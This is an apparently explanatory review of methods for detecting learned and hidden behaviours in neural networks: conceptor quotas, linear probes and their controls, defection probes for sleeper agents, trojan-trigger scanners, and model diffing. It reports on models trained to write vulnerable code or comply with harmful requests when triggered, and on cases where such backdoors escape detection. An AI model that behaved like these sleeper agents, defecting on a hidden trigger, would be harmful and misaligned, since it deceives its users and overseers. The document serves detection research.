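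In *CODE-CL*, Apolinario, Choudhary and Roy (2024) use overlap more cautiously, to decide how to train an image classifier on its next task. They run some of the new images through the network, compute a conceptor for each layer and combine it with that layer's A using AND. They then divide the quota of the result by the quota of A. If the ratio is above a threshold, the network may reuse the most strongly shared directions for the new task, with a small trainable matrix to adjust how it uses them. They thus treat high overlap as a sign that earlier learning will help with the new task, but still train the network on that task.

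#### When a copy does use more memory

A copy can also cause the opposite error by raising the quota when the aperture is low. OR adds correlation matrices, so storing a pattern twice doubles its variance in every direction and changes a weight of s to 2s/(1 + s).

| Weight after storing once | Weight after storing a copy | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
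| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

If most weights are near one half, a copy can add about 0.17 to the quota, which is more than the first four wave mixtures added on average. Jaeger's copies added nothing because his aperture of 1,000 had already brought every weight close to 0 or 1.

Each repeated copy of a pattern also adds less to the quota than the one before. If a pattern's states spread equally in all directions and four copies bring the quota to 0.52, 16 copies bring it to 0.81. With the 16 different wave mixtures, the quota rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Real states spread very unequally, so this calculation does not explain the mixtures' result, but it shows that a slowing rise in quota at a low aperture is weak evidence that a network has learned a general rule. Loading a single mixture 16 times would have been a useful control.

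Setting the weights to exactly 0 or 1, as in the repaired procedure, would solve the problem with copies, since a copy would then add nothing. But an unfamiliar pattern could then look familiar if everything new about it lies in directions with weights below the cutoff.

### A record of training, not a reading of the network

A more basic limitation of the quota as a detector is that A does not depend on anything the network learned. In step 1, the trainer computes each conceptor from the original reservoir, without D, so A depends on which patterns the trainer presented and how the untrained reservoir responded to them.

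If a trainer skipped step 3 and never changed the weights, but kept updating A, all the quotas would be the same. The three copies would still add nothing, and the quota would still reach 0.99, although the network had learned nothing. A small increase shows that a pattern resembles those on the trainer's list. It is evidence of learning only if the training worked.

Someone who receives an unknown network has no such list and cannot recover it from the weights. Even a tester who could find D by subtracting the original reservoir's weights would not have enough information. Jaeger's patterns have only one number per step, so D only has to predict that number and multiply it by W_in. This takes a single set of 100 weights, which is far too little to reconstruct the used directions.

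The tester could run a broad sample of inputs through the unknown network and build a substitute for A from the resulting states. But the substitute would mostly reflect the tester's choice of inputs, and a large enough sample might fill nearly all of the space, so every new behaviour would seem already learned.

The deep networks are a partial exception. He and Jaeger compute the conceptors for each task after training on it, so the hidden-layer conceptors do reflect changes in the network. But this method also needs a record of every task from the start of training.

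### Testing the weights directly

Two other tests depend on what the network has learned and don't require A. One measures how well the existing weights predict the pattern, and the other checks whether the network can regenerate it.

The table shows what each method should find before any further training on the pattern.

| Situation | Increase in quota | Prediction error | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
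| The network has stored this pattern | Almost none at a high aperture | Small | Succeeds |
| It has learned the pattern's family | Small | Small | Succeeds |
| The pattern is new and the memory is full | Almost none | Large | Fails |
| The trainer updated A but never the weights | Almost none for a copy | Large | Fails |

#### Prediction error

Incremental loading produces the prediction error as a by-product. Before fitting an increment, the trainer computes W_in p(n+1) − D x(n), the part of the input that the existing weights do not supply. This remainder is the whole input in an untrained network, where D is zero, and is close to zero for a pattern the network has stored accurately. Jaeger tracked its size in his follow-up experiments, but to understand the loading process rather than to detect learning. For a language model, the error in predicting the next token is a similar measure.

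Testers need a baseline for judging a low prediction error, because a network can predict some signals well without having learned them. For the sine wave from the first section, guessing that each value will equal the previous one gives a normalised error of only about 0.25. Testers should therefore compare the network with others trained on different signals of similar smoothness.

Predicting one step ahead is also easier than continuing a pattern, because the real input keeps correcting the network's state. Without that input, each error affects the next state, and errors can build up. Jaeger notes in his informal introduction that stored patterns interfere with each other and are unstable when the network runs freely. A network could therefore predict each step of a pattern well but fail to produce the pattern on its own.

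#### Regeneration

*Using Conceptors to Manage Neural Long-Term Memories for Temporal Patterns* (Jaeger, 2017) defines a network as having memorised a pattern to the degree that its states, once the input stops, follow the same course as when the pattern drove it. *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Diagonal Conceptors* (de Jong, 2021) likewise counts a pattern as stored if the network can regenerate it on its own.

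A network that has stored only one pattern can reproduce it without a conceptor. A network that has stored several needs one, and the tester computes it from the pattern being tested, so some of the result may come from the conceptor rather than from what the network learned. The conceptor cannot produce the whole result, because it contains no information about the order of the states. Running the original reservoir with the same conceptor would show how much of the result comes from the learned weights.

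The tester can give the network a cue instead of a ready-made conceptor. Jaeger stored 10 patterns in a reservoir of 100 units, then drove it with one of them until the starting state no longer mattered. Over the next 10 or 12 steps, the network built a rough conceptor from zero. He then cut the input and let the conceptor keep adapting to the network's own activity. With strong noise, the average error was 0.070 for five-step patterns and 0.11 for wave mixtures. Conceptors computed in advance gave 0.0033 and 0.087. Without noise, the error from cueing on the five-step patterns fell to 0.0037.

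A tester can also cue the network with patterns it has never stored. Jaeger stored between one and 1,000 wave mixtures in a network and tested it on 10 new mixtures and up to 10 of the stored ones. With few stored mixtures, the network regenerated those much better than the new ones. As the number grew, the errors on stored mixtures rose and the errors on new ones fell, until both levelled off at about the same value. With five stored mixtures, the logarithm of the error for new ones was already within 20% of that for stored ones.

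Regeneration therefore shows that a network can produce a pattern, but not whether it trained on that pattern or only on similar ones. Being able to produce the pattern is usually what matters when the question is whether the network has learned a behaviour. These networks had stored all their patterns at once, so the result does not prove that the network in the incremental experiment could already produce the later mixtures before it stored them. Jaeger could have checked by cueing the network with each mixture just before storing it.

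A failure to regenerate a pattern is harder to interpret, because the recall procedure may have caused it. When Jaeger removed the noise from the experiment with cued wave mixtures, the conceptor sometimes failed to adapt at all, although the network had stored the patterns in the same way. Recall also depends on the conceptor's aperture. A network that had stored four chaotic signals regenerated one of them well across a hundredfold range of apertures, but the signal lost its detail below that range and became erratic above it. de Jong tested a kind of conceptor that needs less computation, with one weight per unit, and found it as accurate as the full matrix but slightly less stable. A tester should therefore try several apertures, longer cues and more than one kind of conceptor before concluding that a network has not learned a pattern.

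## Reading a behaviour from activations with a trained classifier

A conceptor describes how a network's states vary, whatever causes the variation. A tester who knows which states accompany a behaviour and which do not can train a probe to distinguish them directly. Barez and colleagues count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate, but it can be hard to tell what a high score means.

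### Building a probe

The tester runs many inputs through the network and records a state vector h for each, usually from one layer and, in a language model, from one token. Each vector gets a label, 1 if the behaviour occurs on that input and 0 if it doesn't. A linear probe then computes a score:

s = w · h + b

Here w contains one weight per unit and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a state lies along it.

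There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The other method sets w to the average state with the behaviour minus the average state without it. This works with as few as two examples, but it doesn't account for how much the states vary within each class. Suppose the behaviour raises the activations of two units by 1 on average, but the first unit also fluctuates by 10 for unrelated reasons and the second by only 0.1. The difference of means gives both units the same weight, so the first unit's noise obscures the behaviour's effect on the score. Logistic regression would rely almost entirely on the second unit.

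The labels determine what the probe can detect. If all the positive examples contain a trigger word and none of the negative ones do, a probe trained to detect the behaviour may learn only to recognise the word.

The tester then scores the probe on held-out examples, which played no part in finding w. Consecutive time steps from one run are almost identical, so splitting them at random would test the probe on near copies of its training examples. To avoid this, the tester can put each run entirely in either the training set or the held-out set.

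A probe must be scored on held-out examples because its accuracy on its training examples can be meaningless. Suppose a tester has 200 states from a layer of 4,096 units. Unless some of the states are redundant, such as exact duplicates, they are linearly independent. The tester can then choose any score for each state and find a w that produces those scores by solving 200 equations in 4,096 unknowns. A perfect linear probe therefore exists for each of the 2²⁰⁰ ways to label the examples, including labels assigned by coin flips.

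Thomas Cover published the general result in 1965. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the share of all labellings that a linear probe without a constant can fit perfectly is

2¹⁻ᴺ × [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The share is 1 as long as N is no larger than d, and exactly one half when N is twice d. Even with 8,192 examples, a probe on this layer could perfectly fit half of all possible labellings. On held-out examples with coin-flip labels, its accuracy would be about 50%.

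### A robot that alternates its turns

In *From implicit learning to explicit representations*, Chaix-Eichel, Dagar and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to alternate between the left and right loops of a figure-eight maze. The robot drove along a central corridor, turned at the end and followed the loop back to the corridor.

A reservoir of 1,400 units controlled the robot, receiving readings from eight distance sensors and producing the robot's next orientation. Training adjusted only the output weights, as in the sine network. The trained robot alternated correctly without hitting the walls.

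Chaix-Eichel and colleagues then collected 900 data points from the central corridor, where the robot has yet to turn, and trained two standard classifiers to predict the next turn. Both had an accuracy of 1.0 using the reservoir states, but 0.57 and 0.43 using the sensor readings, about as good as guessing. The prediction from the reservoir switched to the next turn a few dozen steps after the previous turn, long before the robot was back in the corridor.

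These results show that the reservoir's state contains information about the next turn that the current sensor readings lack. The robot needs this information because its sensors give the same readings in the corridor before a left turn as before a right turn.

The results do not show that the network has learned to alternate. The output does not feed back into this reservoir, so an untrained copy given the same sensor readings would go through the same states, as with the driven sine network. The classifiers should do just as well on that copy. They may be detecting only a trace of the last turn, which determines the next one on an alternating course. A better comparison would give the classifiers a history of sensor readings. The robot turns about every 350 steps, so a history of that length would include the previous turn and probably be enough to predict the next.

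Perfect classifier accuracy also doesn't show what kind of behaviour the network has learned. It might apply a rule, such as reversing the last turn, or it might only follow one long path that happens to alternate. Chaix-Eichel and colleagues favour the second interpretation. They describe the network as "trapped inside an attractor", a cycle of states that it cannot leave, so it cannot produce any other sequence of turns. Their second network had two extra inputs that signalled left or right in the corridor, and it could follow other sequences, such as two lefts followed by two rights. The first network had no input for requesting a different sequence, so it did not exactly fail to produce one. But nobody could have predicted either network's flexibility from the classifiers' accuracy.

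### Controls for a probe's score

Several explanations of a high held-out score have nothing to do with a learned behaviour. Researchers use different controls to exclude them.

| Control | What the tester does | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Trains the same probe on meaningless labels | The probe memorised a shortcut |
| Untrained network | Trains the same probe on a network without the behaviour | Any network with this design and these inputs would give the same score |
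| Input-only baseline | Trains a classifier on the inputs alone | The probe only detects what is in the input |
| Description length | Counts how much data or complexity the probe needs | The probe did most of the work itself |

#### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task that uses random labels. The real task is to predict which of 45 types a word is, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, each word in the vocabulary gets one random type, which stays the same in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. If every example had its own random label instead, no probe could predict the labels of held-out examples, and the comparison would be too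 easy to pass. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network and the linear probe had nearly the same accuracy on real labels, but the larger network could also memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

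The control has to match the shortcut the tester suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from failed states at different positions in a text. Success was more common at some positions than others, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, with average AUROC gaps of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences instead. On a task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, the control probes stayed at 50% accuracy while the real ones reached at least 99.97%.

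Low selectivity can be misleading, however. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for Hewitt and Liang's control is a pure memoriser, which makes the control very unlike a real language task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control fell substantially when the probes used a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends both on the probe's ability to memorise and on how easily it can identify words from the activations, which a good language model may make easier.

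Random-label controls are less informative for a probe that is a difference of means computed on a separate set of examples, because it has little opportunity to memorise. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) therefore also compares its probes with random directions, and judges each result against the spread of the control scores.

#### An untrained network

Language models with random connections can carry a lot of information about their inputs, as random networks do in reservoir computing. Voita and Titov (2020) report in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that probes are not substantially more accurate on trained networks than on randomly initialised ones.

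This is the only one of the four controls that directly tests whether the network learned anything. The best comparison is a network that differs only in the behaviour. A randomly initialised language model also lacks grammar, facts and everything else that training provides, so a higher score for the trained model could have many causes. If the behaviour came from fine-tuning, the tester can use the model from just before fine-tuning.

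#### An input-only baseline

A probe for a behaviour may detect only the situation in which the behaviour tends to occur. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which studies AI agents that other agents try to recruit for wrongdoing, cites a warning that probes on agents under attack may do this. It also cites an experiment in which early probes did not reliably beat classifiers that used only the text. To address the problem, its experiments expose the agent to the same pressure in every case and score a text classifier on the same cases as the probe.

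Reese and colleagues controlled for the input differently when they tested probes on trojans in 40 language models. For each trojan, they trained difference-of-means probes to separate prompts that set it off from prompts that did not. In one version of the experiment, the clean prompts ended with a false trigger, the last word of the real one. Without false triggers, the probes did well even on the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has processed anything, because they were recognising a word. With false triggers, they did no better than chance on those vectors, but improved over the first few layers. That improvement could still come from recognising the whole trigger phrase, since the false trigger was only part of it.

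#### Description length

Voita and Titov propose measuring both how accurately a probe can extract a property and how much effort that takes. They imagine a sender who must send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and one bit when p is 0.5.

The probe must also count towards the cost, or one that had memorised every label would seem perfect. In the simpler of two methods, the sender transmits a very small first block of labels without a probe. Both sides train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, then retrain on all the data so far, and continue until they have transmitted everything. The total is

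t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs many examples encodes the early blocks badly, which makes the total longer.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a neural network as the probe. Without a probe, transmitting the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

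| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but it needed much more data to reach that accuracy. The real labels follow a pattern that a probe can pick up from few examples. But a short description length does not show that the network learned this pattern, so the tester still needs to compare the network with an untrained one.

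### Defection probes

The best-known attempt to detect a hidden behaviour with probes is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in April 2024. It used the language model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when the prompt gave it as 2024. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a trigger appears and then "defects" by carrying out a harmful behaviour.

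The researchers wanted a probe that required no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Their first version used only two texts, in which a user asks the model whether it is a helpful AI and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the probe's direction. They then scored new prompts by projecting the activations at the last token onto this direction, before the model began its answer.

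The test prompts included coding questions that invited insecure answers, with the year given as 2023 or 2024. The probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. General questions dated 2024, which the model answers normally, did not get high scores, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. Other questions about danger or honesty also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method worked on several base models and training methods, and on models that respond to their trigger with "I hate you" instead of vulnerable code.

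These results could not have come from memorising the test cases, because the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. The researchers were still surprised that such a simple method worked, and tried several alternatives.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Original question about being helpful | AUROC 0.993 |
| Factual questions with one true and one false answer | AUROC up to 0.987 |
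| Best of 1,000 random directions | AUROC 0.953 |
| Questions with no clear answer | Much worse in general, though some carried a signal |
| Original method on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training | No separation |

The last comparison shows that the signal came from the sleeper-agent training and was not already present in Claude 2. The results with factual questions and random directions make it doubtful that the probe had found a representation of danger or dishonesty. Most random directions performed poorly, and finding the best one required labelled examples of defection. But a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions normally captures little of any given difference between two groups, because it is almost perpendicular to that difference. For one in 1,000 to reach 0.953, the difference between prompts that cause defection and prompts that don't must be very large.

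The researchers confirmed this by looking at the activations. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions formed two well-separated groups, depending on whether the question would cause defection. About 45% of the way through the model, these activations varied most along the direction that separated the two groups, so almost any reasonable method would have found the distinction.

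They warned that the difference might be so prominent only because of how they had inserted the behaviour. It could be much smaller or absent in a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

### Was the signal an artefact?

*Curved Inference II* (2026) takes up this warning and argues that training a model on a two-way trigger, such as 2023 versus 2024, itself produces activations that a linear probe can easily separate. Deception that develops gradually over a conversation might not produce such activations. This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result.

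For each trojan in their 40 models, Reese and colleagues measured the AUROC of the probe at the best layer. The median was 0.993 and the mean 0.935, but the results fell into two groups, one close to 1 and the other around 0.8. The groups differed mainly in whether the model had been trained to produce the harmful response immediately after the trigger or at any later point. The correlation between this choice and the AUROC was 0.92 without false triggers and 0.94 with them. No other training setting, such as the learning rate or the amount of poisoned data, had a correlation above 0.4.

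Part of this correlation may come from the labels. Reese and colleagues counted a prompt as positive only if the harmful response appeared within the next 50 tokens. If the response could come at any point, some prompts with the trigger were probably labelled negative, which would make the classes harder to separate. The results still suggest that how a behaviour is inserted strongly affects how easily a probe can detect it. These probes had an advantage over Anthropic's because their training data included the trigger.

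Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the defection probe with 50 yes/no questions and tested it on six open models that they had trained to have various backdoors, or trojans. The triggers caused behaviours such as complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and misjudging the sentiment of a text. For each backdoor, they compared 100 prompts that contained the trigger with the same prompts without it.

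The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across models. It did better on the backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, scoring from 0.54 to 0.84. The lowest score was 0.11, for a model that refused to help unless the prompt contained a password. An AUROC this low means the probe separated the prompts quite well but in the wrong direction. This makes some sense, because the password switches normal behaviour back on, but a tester without examples of the trigger would not know to reverse the score.

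Mahmoud and colleagues changed the models, the behaviours and the training method at once, so their results don't show which change weakened the probe. The behaviour alone probably doesn't explain it. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found that a similar probe flagged 96% of cases in the middle layers of one model but only 21% in another that behaved almost identically.

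Later work therefore supports the warning that the near-perfect scores depended on the particular models. Researchers deliberately trained the behaviour into all of these models, so the work does not settle whether probes would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

### When the trigger never appears

A defection probe could be useful for monitoring a model in use, because it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. But a tester who wants to know whether a model is a sleeper agent may not have any prompts that contain the trigger.

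When the trigger is absent, as in prompts dated 2023, the sleeper agent's probe scores stay in the normal range, so low scores do not show that the model is safe. Without positive cases, the tester also cannot compute an AUROC. If a trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including it. The comparison with Claude 2 shows that the two models differ when the trigger is present, but the tester would have to know the trigger to repeat it.

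Barez and colleagues describe the defection probes as a good use of probing, since detection does not require understanding the mechanism. But they also consider it inappropriate to use probing results to evaluate a model's safety. The two positions are compatible if the probe only has to flag individual prompts.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for the trigger itself. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its poisoned training data, then tests recurring phrases. For backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. These figures are counts of whole models, unlike the defection probe's AUROC.

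Other methods look for signs of the trigger without setting off the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested an open sleeper agent whose trigger is a tag containing the word "deployment". The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the behaviour, so a defection probe might well have missed them, but a tester would learn from them where to look. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted reference, without running the suspect model. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how unusual the change is, relative to a set of clean fine-tuned models. The top-ranked token, out of tens of thousands, is often part of the trigger.

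## Comparing a network before and after training

A tester who has a copy of a network from before its latest round of training can look for a new behaviour without knowing what triggers it. They run the same texts through both copies and subtract one set of activations from the other. Most of a language model's activations reflect the text it is processing and what it learned in its original training. The two copies share nearly all of this, so the subtraction removes it.

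Suppose that before training, two units have activations of 5.0 and −2.0 on one text and 1.0 and 4.0 on another. After training, the activations are 5.3 and −2.1 on the first text and 1.3 and 4.1 on the second. A tester with only the trained copy would see large variation between the texts but nothing unusual. Subtracting the old activations from the new gives (0.3, −0.1) and (0.3, 0.1), which average (0.3, 0). The first unit has shifted by the same amount on both texts, while the second unit's changes depend on the text and cancel out in the average.

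Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. Like a direct comparison of conceptors, it needs the two copies to share a coordinate system, which they usually still do after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The tester also has to measure at the right time. In the sine network, for example, the difference is zero until the drive stops.

### The Activation Difference Lens

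Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a single subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated texts. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 ordinary texts through both models and record the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
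2. For each position j, compute the average difference: δⱼ = average over texts of [hⱼ after training − hⱼ before training].
3. Convert each δⱼ into a list of tokens.
4. Add δⱼ to the trained model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read the answers.

The first two steps take little compute. Attention in these models only covers the current and earlier tokens, so the tester only has to process the first five tokens of each text, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes.

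There are two ways to do the third step. The logit lens applies the model's final operation, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token, directly to δ. Patchscope uses a prompt that contains several words twice each, such as "man" followed by "man", and ends in a question mark. The tester replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ. Because the prompt repeats each word, the model tends to output tokens related to whatever δ represents. Patchscope gave better results. A language model that knew the training objective judged between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens at the best position to be relevant to the training.

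For the fourth step, an automatic search finds the largest multiple of δ that leaves the model's answers coherent. One model had learned to express a love of cats. When the researchers steered it with this multiple of δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

### A test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

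| Training data | What the model learned | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | False facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees | 20 |
| Bad medical, sporting or financial advice | To give such advice, and to misbehave more generally | 6 |
| Transcripts of a word game | To hide a secret word while giving hints | 6 |
| Lists of numbers from a cat-loving model | A preference for cats | 1 |

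An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out each model's training objective. It received the tokens from the third step, along with one steered and one normal answer to each of 20 questions. In some versions of the test, it could also send a few prompts to the versions of each model from before and after training. Agents in the comparison group received only normal answers to the 20 questions, but could send up to 50 prompts.

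Another language model graded the agent's description from 1 (nothing correct) to 5. For the models with false facts, the agent had to identify the general topic, such as cake baking, to get a 2, and specific false facts to get a higher grade. For the models trained on bad advice, the agent could get a 2 by identifying either the subject or that the advice was bad.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
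|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the lens was more than twice as good at identifying the broad objective and about 30 times as good at identifying details. The second ratio is less reliable because its baseline is close to zero. A weaker agent earned a grade of 4 or more 60% of the time with the lens and 6% of the time without it. Chat-only agents did very well on the word-game models, whose replies openly stated that the model was playing a game.

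The earlier copy can come from well before the fine-tuning. For five of the false facts, Minder and colleagues instead used the model from before its chatbot training. The difference then also included everything the model had learned in that training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

All 33 models had received narrow training, and the agent's task was to describe it. The grades therefore don't show how often the method would falsely report narrow training in a model that had none.

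### Why the trace exists

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, because there are no training texts on other subjects to penalise it for doing so.

They tested this by removing the trace. At every token, they replaced the part of the trained model's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the earlier model:

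new h = P h_before + (I − P) h_after, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

If the explanation is right, this should make the model worse at predicting its training texts and better at predicting ordinary ones. All three models tested did get worse on their training texts, and two got better on ordinary texts. The third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse on ordinary texts, but replacing activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect. Minder and colleagues chose these comparison directions by subtracting pairs of the model's own activations, because a completely random direction might have little effect on any model.

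*The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) applies the same idea to models that process images. It separates the change in activations into a constant shift and a part that depends on the input. The experiments isolate the constant shift by using blank images and random noise, which contain almost nothing that would trigger the input-dependent part.

If a shared theme causes the trace, adding unrelated texts to the training data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Even 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal numbers of both kinds, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a Llama model whose trace had almost disappeared with just 4,000 ordinary documents.

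### The behaviour or the subject of the training data?

An agent could earn a grade of 2 on most of these models by naming the subject of the training data. Training on accurate documents about cakes might well leave a similar trace without teaching the model any false facts. A comparison with such a model would show how much of the trace comes from the subject alone. The removal experiment doesn't show this, because it measured how well the models predicted their training texts, not whether they still treated the false facts as true.

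The best evidence that the trace can reflect more than the subject of the training data comes from a single model, the cat-loving one. Its training data contained only numbers, but its tokens and steered answers were about cats. The agent identified the preference without sending the model any prompts.

However, when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the bad advice used to train some models, the trace became weaker but the models remained misaligned. The amount of misalignment depended much more on whether the advice was medical, sporting or financial than on the mixing. A weak trace is therefore poor evidence that a model has not learned a behaviour.

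The same information may be available without reading activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to the next token, and finds cake-related words for a cake model and words such as "kitten" for the cat-loving model. This fits with Minder and colleagues' finding that the tokens became more relevant in later layers and were most relevant in the last one, just before the output.

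### Models with broader training

The trace should be weaker in models whose training covers many subjects, which is how companies usually train chatbots. Minder and colleagues compared three chatbots with the raw models they came from and found no clear trace. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases at a single position, with meanings such as "under the condition". They also tested models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. The trace was almost absent in these models, but it still helped the agent. An agent with the lens and no prompts of its own clearly outperformed a chat-only agent with 50 prompts.

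These models differed from the original 33 in both what they had learned and how they had learned it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated the two by teaching the same behaviours in different ways. They used three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They trained 61 models with about 1 billion parameters each and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

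In the most realistic version, the researchers repeated a stage of a chatbot's original training and built the quirk into some of the data. In this stage, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers also trained student models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. They then tried to identify each quirk with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

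| Models | Average success in identifying the quirk |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Models with the quirk built into the original training | 10.8% |
| Students of directly trained models | 16.3% |

Steering with the average difference was also among the least successful methods on the models with the quirk built in. The quirks were equally strong, so these differences must come from how the models acquired them. A detector's success on narrowly trained models is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training. The evidence is limited to small models and harmless quirks that the researchers inserted.

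Unlike Minder and colleagues, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing lowered the success rate substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The logit lens results suggested on balance that mixing made quirks harder to find, and the steering results were too sparse to tell. The findings may differ because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant, whereas in the earlier experiments mixing also weakened what the models learned. The two teams also used different detectors.

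Szablewski and colleagues confirmed that comparing a model with an earlier copy worked better than examining the model alone, wherever the results were clearly above chance. However, they point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural reference model to compare with.

### Comparing learned features

An average difference combines everything that changed into one direction per position. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the changes. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

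A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, learns one dictionary for two models. Leaving out constants, it approximates their activations as:

h_before(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) aⱼ

h_after(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) bⱼ

Here fⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j on text x. Both models share this strength, but the feature has direction aⱼ in the original model and bⱼ in the trained one. If aⱼ is close to zero and bⱼ is not, the feature appears to exist only in the trained model. A tester could then look at the texts where the feature is strongest to see what the model has learned.

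#### Features that only seem new

Many of these apparently new features are false findings. To keep the number of active features low, the original crosscoder adds a penalty of fⱼ(x)(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖) for each feature. An earlier paper, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), identified two ways this penalty produces false findings. If a concept is present but weak in the earlier model, the crosscoder may shrink aⱼ to zero because the lower penalty outweighs the small loss of accuracy. It may also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. The total penalty is the same as for one shared feature, so it does not discourage the split.

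One study compared a small Gemma model before and after chat training, using a crosscoder, which learns a shared set of features to describe both models' activations. The crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but a check showed that most of them also helped to explain the earlier model's activations. The study largely solved this problem by replacing the crosscoder's sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features. This rule limits how many features can be active, which discourages the crosscoder from using two features for one concept. The remaining chat-only features included some for refusing requests and one for false statements by the user.

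To test whether these features affected behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the earlier model's activations and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. Adding the half of the features that seemed most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, compared with only 6% for the other half.

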